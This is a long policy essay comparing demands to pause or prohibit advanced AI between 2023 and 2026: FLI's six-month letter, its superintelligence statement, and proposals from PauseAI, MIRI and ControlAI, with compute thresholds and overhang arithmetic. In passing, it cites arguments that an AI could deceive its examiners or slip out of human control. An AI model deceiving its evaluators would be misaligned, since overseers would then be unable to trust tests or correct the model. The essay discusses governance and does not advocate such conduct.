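# From pausing AI to prohibiting superintelligence: how the demands changed, 2023 to 2026

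## What a demand to pause or ban AI specifies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable.

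GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model when the letter came out, and a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, as FLI defined it in 2025, and nobody has built it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that is about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks.

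The letter appears to demand a pause and the statement a ban. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to some stated activity that people expect to end, either on a date or once some condition holds. A prohibition, or ban, forbids an activity by default, though it may include conditions for lifting it. But a moratorium with a demanding condition and a ban with a condition for lifting are nearly the same rule, and people who write about AI use the words interchangeably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the 2025 statement under a headline about a "Superintelligence Moratorium". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether stopping could be in a state's own interest, also calls it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety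 measures. His remark appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for the October 2025 launch, which FLI's website now dates to March 2026.

A reader learns fairly little from whether a demand is called a pause or a ban. Its effect depends on what it restricts, whom it binds, when the restriction starts, when or on what condition it ends, and who decides that it may end.

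Four organisations wrote many of the demands. FLI is an American nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. PauseAI describes itself as an international citizens' movement, organised as a federation of local groups (PauseAI, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in California whose staff have drafted an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. ControlAI is a nonprofit in Britain and the United States that drafts bills and lobbies politicians, according to its *About Us* page. It wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence.

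### The five things to settle

In 2023 FLI wanted to restrict only training, and only above a certain level. Training is the stage, before a model is put to use, when developers run it over very large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI stressed that it did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

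*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a more restrictive draft treaty. It would cap the size of training runs and forbid research into better training methods. Any cluster of chips beyond the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models. Other demands are aimed less directly at the models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation.

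The systems a group wants to restrict can differ from the ones it fears. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI aims to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence before people know how to control it. Publicly, the group demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, a much wider class of systems. They call the pause an instrument, simple and concrete enough to organise a movement around, and would back a better one if it emerged.

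FLI asked for an immediate pause in 2023 but gave no start date in 2025. A law needs a start date, and the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted for the United Kingdom, would take effect three months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. A pause can also start when a set condition is met. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory described a treaty under which countries would pause AI once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found its risks unacceptable. *The Closing Window* (2026) covers how governments could prepare for such a moment by keeping the ability to restrain AI later, for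 instance by moving large chip clusters into monitored data centres.

The demands differ most in how the restraint would end. A fixed-term restraint ends after a stated period. One example, from outside the pause debate, is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that even a fixed date leaves open what discovery would justify ending the moratorium early or extending it.

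An open-ended restraint has no end date but usually has a condition for lifting it. PauseAI (2024) wanted no training of systems beyond GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It added that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) requires "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe, which would probably take years or decades of work. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a mixture of fixed and conditional restraint. The restraint would first last for a fixed period, at the start of which states would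 set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for what comes after.

FLI's "at least 6 months" fits these categories a little awkwardly. It is a minimum, and FLI did not say what would let the labs resume after that. The labs and outside experts were to use the time to write safety protocols strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but FLI did not make finishing them a condition for restarting. It conceded in the FAQs that the wider governance work would take longer than six months. It also cited as a precedent the halt that biologists called on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. That halt led to a 1975 conference at Asilomar where scientists and officials agreed on safety rules, so it was closer to a conditional pause than a fixed-term one. Still, six months was the only measure of length in the letter, so it makes sense to class the request as fixed-term.

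Whom a demand binds depends partly on who could break it. The 2023 letter was a request to the labs, with a government moratorium as the fallback if they did not act quickly. FLI thought only a very small pool of developers could train such models. The 2025 statement is not addressed to anyone, although a prohibition presumably needs a government to enact it. MIRI's draft binds states because Scher and colleagues think a halt in one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they want the two countries to lead a coalition that includes nearly every other country. ControlAI's bill would bind anyone working in the United Kingdom, including the state, but would not cover work done wholly abroad.

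Somebody also has to decide when the restraint may end. FLI named nobody in 2023. In 2025 it set two tests, broad scientific consensus and public buy-in, but did not say who would judge them, how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether a poll would be enough to establish buy-in. PauseAI and MIRI do name a body. PauseAI proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. A condition such as "until it is safe" is strict or lax depending on who applies it. A council of two rival powers, each worried that the other is cheating, might read it very differently from a panel of scientists.

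### GPT-4 and superintelligence as limits

"More powerful than GPT-4" refers to an existing system, so a lab planning a training run in 2023 could compare its plan with GPT-4 before starting. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). FLI wrote in the FAQs that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for how powerful a model is, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. PauseAI later counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had over 10^12 parameters, took over 10^25 FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An inspector could check the parameters and the FLOP, but forecasting capabilities requires judgement.

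A limit of this kind takes effect at once, because the next generation of models would cross it. It also ages. The line that lay at the frontier in March 2023 is far behind it in 2026. And a limit written in FLOP weakens even if nobody touches it, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If C is the compute that some capability takes today, then after t years it takes

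C / 3^t.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP now would need only 10^24 in about two years and one month. A lab could then reach it without ever exceeding a cap of 10^24. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold by itself. This is why they want to restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

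Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is nothing to compare a new model with. On the day a ban took effect, every lab could truthfully say that its current model was not superintelligent. The statement covers "development", which must include some of the work that leads to superintelligence, but FLI did not say where ordinary work on a better model starts to count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had written in TIME in March 2023 that the important thresholds may not be obvious and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. A lab might therefore learn that it had broken the ban only afterwards.

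Enforcing such a ban therefore requires a limit on something measurable and well short of superintelligence. MIRI's version prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and because it wants to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Some models that existed in 2025 already exceeded the cap, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24. The cap is also a tenth of 10^25, the figure PauseAI used for GPT-4. MIRI's plan for enforcing a ban on superintelligence thus limits compute more tightly than PauseAI's pause at GPT-4, even though such a ban sounds narrower because it would leave most AI alone.

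The definition matters for the same reason. In the press release for the 2025 statement, Hardin defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's web page uses "essentially all". In 2026, two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, set a much lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That covers AGI and, on a loose reading, perhaps some models already on sale. ControlAI's bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police, and it makes no comparison of intelligence.

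### Two changes between 2023 and 2025

FLI's two texts differ in what they restrict and in how the restriction ends. These are separate choices, and the table shows the four ways to combine them.

| What the demand restricts | Ends after a stated period | Ends when a condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Systems beyond GPT-4, a level already reached | FLI's letter, 2023 | PauseAI, 2024 |
| Superintelligence, a level not yet reached | A ten-year ban, for example | FLI's statement, 2025 |

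PauseAI's 2024 proposal keeps the GPT-4 threshold from FLI's letter but replaces the six-month limit with a condition. This is good evidence that campaigners could drop the deadline without making superintelligence their target. The ten-year ban is only an illustration of the opposite case, in which the target changes but the demand still has a fixed end date. Metzinger's moratorium to 2050 follows that pattern, with conscious machines as the target.

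An explanation of one change may therefore not explain the other. For example, if critics persuaded FLI that six months was an arbitrary figure, that would explain why the 2025 text has no end date, but not why it is about superintelligence instead of the next model after GPT-4.

A proposal can also combine rows. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

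## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

FLI's letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later, sooner than FLI had planned. Someone shared the embargoed text on social media, and people added false names to the signatory list before FLI had a proper way to check them. By the night of 28 March, over 1,100 people had signed, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). An early draft mistakenly listed "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to pause, as Wired first reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5, and the final version does not mention it.

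FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign.

### The argument before the request

The request for a pause comes about halfway through the letter, after the argument for it. FLI wrote that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that labs were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation, and it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The 2025 condition of public buy-in addresses the same objection.

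FLI then set a rule that labs should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects. FLI put the rule in bold, and Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students who studied early signatories, call it the letter's thesis in *Why They're Worried*.

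This rule has no date. It forbids an activity by default and gives a condition for lifting the ban, as the 2025 statement does, but it covers more, since "powerful AI systems" is a much wider class than superintelligence. FLI did not say who "we" are, how anyone would measure the confidence, or how the rule related to the end of the pause. A lab that took the rule literally would have to keep waiting after the sixth month until that confidence existed. The 2023 letter therefore already contained an open-ended restraint as a principle, but FLI's request to the labs was for a six-month pause.

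FLI quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast their compute grew. FLI responded, "We agree. That point is now." But FLI was asking for a halt, which went further than the review and slower growth OpenAI had described.

### The terms of the pause

FLI addressed "all AI labs", but very few of them were near GPT-4's level. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments published three weeks after the letter, includes a chart that puts the compute for GPT-4 about 700% above that for the next largest model, Google's Minerva. The GPT-4 figure was an outside estimate because OpenAI had not published the real one, so other labs knew only roughly where the limit lay. On the chart's numbers, Google could have trained a model with several times Minerva's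 compute and still complied, so the pause would have held OpenAI back while its rivals caught up. FLI was also slightly inconsistent about the limit, writing "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter and "larger than GPT-4" in the FAQs, although a larger model is not always more capable.

At an MIT event in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later, a senator asked him where the law should draw a line. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. FLI had also proposed a compute measure in its FAQs, but Altman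 wanted it for licensing rather than a pause.

Altman also told the MIT audience that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 "for some time", and at the Senate hearing on 16 May he said the company had no plans to train it within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). So OpenAI could apparently have promised a six-month pause on GPT-5 without changing its plans.

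But a company can change a plan whenever it likes, and FLI wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". It believed that the labs would welcome a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This only works if each lab can see that the others have stopped, and, as Wired pointed out, FLI did not say how they would. The policy paper proposed measures that would have helped. Governments would monitor compute use in data centres, cloud providers would check who their customers were, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These measures would have required new rules, and some would have required new hardware. In the spring of 2023 the labs would mostly have had to take each other's word. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman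 and Kupiec that a pause was improbable partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop.

If the labs could not arrange a pause "quickly", FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify when governments should act or how long their moratorium should last, since "at least 6 months" applied only to the labs' own pause. In a footnote, FLI listed technologies on which society had already "hit pause": human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. Most of these are closer to the open-ended prohibition that FLI asked for in 2025 than to a six-month pause. Countries that outlawed human cloning did not limit the ban to six months, and FLI presumably did not want eugenics to resume.

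### Why six months

FLI never showed why it chose six months rather than three or twelve. When it discussed in its FAQs what could happen in six months, it said the racing companies might use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It also said the pause could help to "channel the political will" for the slower work of governance.

Only one argument in the FAQs depends on the pause's length, and it concerns other countries. FLI wrote that a six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That is a reason to keep a pause short, but it has no bearing on whether six months would be enough for the safety work. This argument may not fully explain the figure, but it makes six months look more like the longest halt that competition would allow than an estimate of how long the work would take.

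The words "at least" weaken this defence. FLI's FAQs, published on 31 March, described the request as a pause "for 6 months", but an item in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* the same day (Akhil, 2023) kept the letter's "at least 6 months". The reply about catching up covers the whole pause only if six months was a fixed length. If it was a minimum, FLI would have needed another reply for any time beyond it. MIRI's later estimate of how soon a Chinese company could catch up suggests that even a six-month pause may have left little margin, although the gap may have been larger in 2023 and FLI wanted every key actor to stop.

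In the policy paper, FLI described the pause in yet another way. It repeated "at least six months", but a few paragraphs later it wrote that it had called on labs to pause "until they have protocols in place" that would make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That "until", which is not in the letter, makes the protocols the condition for ending the pause. It may be a loose paraphrase, since FLI announced no change. Still, by mid-April the same FLI document contained both a minimum term and a condition for ending the pause, and a lab that wanted to comply could not have told which applied.

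### What was to happen in the meantime

Outside experts were to help write the labs' safety protocols and audit them. The letter's standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", is very strict. FLI said in a footnote that there was ample legal precedent for it, but its example was a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker standard, because a system can meet it even if its safety is far from certain.

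FLI's policy paper also cited an estimate that only about 100 researchers worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe. That was probably an undercount, but AI had attracted nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022. Labs could move their own staff onto the problem, and FLI wanted them to shift research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. But it is hard to see how they would have met the standard by September.

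For governments, FLI made seven recommendations:

- independent auditors should certify high-risk general-purpose systems before release;
- developers should complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of compute;
- each country should set up an AI agency;
- developers should be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if nobody proves that they were careless;
- developers should watermark their models so that they can trace leaks, as Meta could not when its LLaMA model leaked that March;
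- governments should spend more on safety research, including at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI lab;
- new standards should help people to tell AI-generated content from the real thing.

FLI had told governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act, but the programme it then sent them did not include one. It proposed ordinary regulation for governments to adopt whether or not the labs paused. FLI admitted that governments might not manage all of it "within a six month window", but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they worked. This is probably the best case for a short pause in any of FLI's texts from that spring, because it does not require regulators to finish in time. They would still gain six months to work on rules while the technology changed less, though they would lose that advantage when training resumed unless the main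 rules were in force by then.

### Who signed, and what they expected

FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the counter on its website stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Other totals from 2023 are inconsistent. FLI reported over 30,000 in its newsletter on 31 March but over 20,000 in its policy paper in mid-April, while Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000. Some of the higher figures may include names FLI had not checked.

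Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the best-known signatories. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, also signed, as did three DeepMind researchers, one of them a co-founder of FLI. Roose (2023) noted in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few others from the leading labs signed.

Signing the letter did not imply strong support for a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of getting such a pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". These signatories had instead wanted to slow AI development more generally, by giving cautious companies a justification for holding back, prompting regulators to act or getting the public's attention.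 Bengio also wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed to alert the public. The sample is small, and people who replied may differ from those who did not. But early signatories are the group in which one would most expect to find people who believed in a six-month pause. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, later told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either.

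### Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium

TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on 29 March, as the letter was making the news. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and he respected the letter's signatories, including MIRI's own executive director, Nate Soares. He refrained from signing because he thought FLI understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it".

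FLI had written about AI that was competitive with humans, but Yudkowsky was concerned with AI smarter than humans. He expected that building such a system under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that it would not care about people by default, and that although it might be possible to make it care, nobody knew how. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he argued that a failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it, so the first serious attempt would have to succeed.

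He also argued that six months was too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. That would be 30 years, or sixty times the length of FLI's pause. He wrote that he would back a plan that needed only a six-month pause if there were one.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold and cap the compute for any training run. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms would make a fixed limit less effective. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk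 of nuclear war. In notes added over the next two days, he denied that he was proposing a nuclear first strike. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that he preferred to be open about what enforcement could involve. He did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

He set no condition for lifting the moratorium. One can infer that he wanted it to last until people knew how to build such a system safely, but he did not propose a test or name anyone to apply it. FLI was more specific in 2025.

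Yudkowsky also disagreed with FLI about tactics. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. These reports were anecdotal, and he cited no poll. He thought people who reacted this way deserved to hear what it would really take to stop AGI, and should not "be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it".

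How convincing readers find Yudkowsky's essay depends mostly on how likely they think extinction is. In a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, which FLI cites in its policy paper, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. A 10% chance is alarming, but it is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Someone who accepts that estimate might well support a long halt but refuse to risk a nuclear war to enforce it.

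### A warning without a demand

On 30 May 2023 the heads of three leading labs signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not ask for a pause or any other specific action. The three were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

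Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the sentence was deliberately short. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks and remedies, and thought a list of thirty interventions would dilute the message. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many of the prominent signatories had not signed the March letter, and that the 22-word statement had hardly more of the nuance Altman had found lacking in that letter.

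The lab heads may have signed the statement but not the letter partly because they accepted the danger and rejected only the pause. Altman was asking the Senate for a licensing agency that same month, which supports this explanation. But FLI's March letter also accused the labs of an "out-of-control race", while the statement blamed nobody. Few executives would sign such an accusation against their own company, whatever they thought of a pause.

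FLI endorsed the statement the day it came out and added demands that the statement lacked. *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called for international agreements like those on nuclear and biological weapons, audits before large training runs, and official approval before the most capable systems went into use. The last demand was a pause on systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art". FLI did not say how long this pause should last, and it no longer used GPT-4 as the limit.

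Further down, FLI quoted its March request and complained that after two months there had been "no hint of a pause". Almost four of the six months remained. FLI could evidently ask for a pause with no end date before its first deadline passed, so the passing of that deadline cannot be the whole reason it later stopped naming a period. However, the request with no end date is only one line in a list, and FLI may have left out the period for brevity, since it quoted the original wording a few paragraphs below.

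## Why critics rejected a fixed six-month term

FLI's six months drew criticism within days. Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, put four questions to the people who had signed the letter. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who was then spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, and he did not think extreme caution about AI was absurd. He wrote that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. But first he wanted to know:

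- whether the case for a pause would have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio or the internet;
- why the pause should last six months, and not six weeks or six years;
- how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or that pausing had become riskier than carrying on;
- how people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive could now call it an existential danger.

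The charge of inconsistency applies only to some signatories and has no bearing on how long a pause should be. The comparison with the printing press is fairer, but FLI could answer that its letter was about systems that might come to rival people at general tasks, which nobody feared a printing press would do.

Aaronson was "deeply confused" by the six-month term until a friend in academic AI explained his own reason for signing the letter. Researchers had started writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, and OpenAI made that work obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. They were now writing about GPT-4 and expected GPT-5 to make that work obsolete too. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. The underlying argument is decent. If safety research falls behind because its subject keeps changing, a short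 halt helps even if nobody finishes anything. FLI made much the same point when it wrote of holding the moving target still.

FLI's six-month term did not follow from the work FLI wanted done. That was a better reason to reject it than its being somewhat arbitrary, which is true of any term, as it is of any speed limit. Alexis Hunt, a reader of Aaronson's blog, tried to derive a better number and settled on 18 months, which would give a government enough time to draft rules but not enough to put them off. Hunt argued that a shorter pause would end before the rules existed, so the government would have to extend it, and after one extension it would be hard to refuse the next. On this view, a six-month pause was more likely than an 18-month one to become open-ended.

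Aaronson's question about when to resume was harder for FLI, which had set a safety standard without making it a condition for restarting. He thought Yudkowsky's supporters could answer all four of his questions consistently. On resuming, they would say that scaling would be safe only when people understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it would do nothing bad. This was Aaronson's reconstruction, since Yudkowsky had set no such condition in TIME. Nobody knows whether such an explanation is possible, and Aaronson had also asked why the precautionary principle (roughly, that one should not proceed until one knows it is safe) would not then apply forever. A fixed date avoids that problem because training resumes on that date regardless of what researchers have learned. Without a date, supporters of a pause no longer have to justify six months, but they have more need to say what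 would end it.

### The debate of September 2023

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate about pausing AI, which opened on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 September 2023, nearly six months after the date on the letter. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about human extinction. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary for his blog, Scott Alexander (2023) sorted the positions into five groups.

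| Position | When the restraint would end | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause: labs stop for six months or so | On a date | Nobody |
| Surgical pause: leading labs stop just before AI becomes dangerous | When rivals have nearly caught up | Rohin Shah, with a different rule for ending it |
| Regulatory pause: large training runs stop while governments prepare | When a regulator is ready | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen |
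| Total stop | No planned end | Rob Bensinger, Holly Elmore |
| No pause | Does not apply | Nora Belrose |

Many participants had signed FLI's letter, yet according to Alexander the organisers could not find one person to argue for what it requested. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for something else. This matches what early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec. But the participants were forecasters, campaigners against extinction risk and longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future), and six months looks trivial to someone who fears extinction. The debate is therefore weaker evidence about people who signed because they worried about disinformation or jobs.

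Alexander was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause, though he expected an AI regulator to be far too cautious. He compared it with the American system for approving medicines, under which most drugs are safe but approval costs so much that few new ones appear each year. He thought that people who feared extinction should perhaps accept such a result. But a regulator would not be enough if an AI could deceive its examiners or was dangerous even to test, which is the argument for a total stop. Alexander doubted that a total stop could last more than a few decades, because chips and training methods would improve until people could train advanced AI on a laptop.

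### Too short to matter, or too costly

Alexander gave three reasons for rejecting the simple pause. Most people thought the labs would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The pause would also create a compute overhang, and careful developers would lose their lead over less careful ones. He saw one benefit, extra time for safety research and political preparation, but thought a simple pause would use that time badly.

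The point about preparation fits OpenAI, since Altman said in May 2023 that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months. But his statement weakens the other two points. A pause that does not delay a lab's training run cannot make the lab lose its lead, and it leaves no extra hardware to use when the pause ends. So for any one lab, critics could hardly argue that six months was both useless and harmful.

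Critics argued that if American labs paused and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs would be closer behind when the pause ended. Within one country, the companies that care most about safety would also lose ground, because they are the most likely to comply. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. In Alexander's example, China was two years behind, so a six-month pause would use up a quarter of the lead. The gap now looks smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). A six-month pause would use up at least half of that lead and perhaps all of it.

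FLI replied that all the key actors should stop together. Alexander added that "China will never agree" is no reason to avoid negotiating, since a government can draft a treaty and sign only if enough others do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The lost lead is a problem for any pause that rivals do not join, not just a six-month one, and it gets worse the longer the pause lasts.

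### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is hardware capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Alexander argued that a pause would barely slow progress in algorithms and would not slow progress in hardware. He expected every company to rush to use the accumulated progress at once when the pause ended. He thought gradual progress was safer because developers could find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before building much stronger ones.

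A simple model shows how large the jump might be. Suppose the most compute that a lab could put into one training run grows by a factor of g each year, and keeps growing at that rate during a pause of T years. When the pause ends, the lab can train with more compute than at the start by a factor of

g^T.

The table gives the result for two illustrative values of g.

| Growth per year | After six months | After five years |
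|---|---|---|
| g = 4 | 2 | 1,024 |
| g = 1.4 | about 1.2 | about 5.4 |

Both values are plausible. Compute for the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, because developers are spending more and buying better chips. A rate of 1.4 is slightly above what better chips alone provide. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, noted that the amount of computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.3 times a year. At that rate the factor is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty.

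A six-month pause therefore produces a small jump on either assumption. Even a doubling is much less than the roughly eightfold gap between Google's Minerva and GPT-4 on FLI's own chart. After a five-year pause, the jump could be fivefold or 1,000-fold, depending almost entirely on the choice of g.

Some people expect much faster growth. One reader, replying to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, imagined a three-year pause. The reader multiplied 64 for better chips by 64 for better algorithms and 8 for higher spending, which makes about 32,000, or a factor of 32 per year (g = 32). Even at that rate, a six-month pause would give a factor of only 5.7. The 64 for chips looks too high. The reader assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times faster than the one before, but the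 two generations the reader compared came out about two years apart. At Belrose's rate, chips would improve by a factor of about 2.3 in three years.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes the model's assumption that growth would continue as before. It argues that AI labs create much of the demand for chips, data centres and researchers, so investment in all three would fall if labs could not train larger models, and the labs would not fully catch up to where they would have been without a pause. Readers objected that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, that people would go on using existing models, and that research outside the largest training runs would continue. The effect depends heavily on the length of the pause, because companies plan factories and data centres years ahead. Six months would barely change growth, while five years would give investors more reason to hold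 back. The essay's argument therefore weakens the large five-year figure more than the six-month one, which was already small.

A lab could not use a thousand times more compute overnight, because it would first have to build and debug a much larger training run. Without a pause, labs would have had at least as much compute by the same date and would have trained dangerous models earlier. A pause can, however, shorten the final approach to superintelligence, when researchers have the most informative models to study. The essay argues that researchers lose time only if labs get through the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Someone who expects the final approach to take a couple of years without a pause would have to believe that labs could use up the overhang in months to conclude that a pause loses researchers time.

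Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If they spread this over L years, it must catch up with growth during the pause and also keep pace with growth while they are lifting it, so it has to rise each year by a factor of

g^(1 + T/L).

If a five-year pause is followed by a five-year release, the limit grows each year of the release by the square of the normal yearly growth factor, g. With g = 1.4, the limit roughly doubles every year. With g = 4, it rises sixteenfold every year, which is not gradual. Belrose made the same point without the formula, and doubted that governments would manage a careful release.

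She also noticed that a limit on training does not stop existing models from improving. With cheaper chips, a model can try out many ideas, compare them and check its own work, so it gives better answers. Existing models would therefore have got a little better during the six-month pause FLI proposed.

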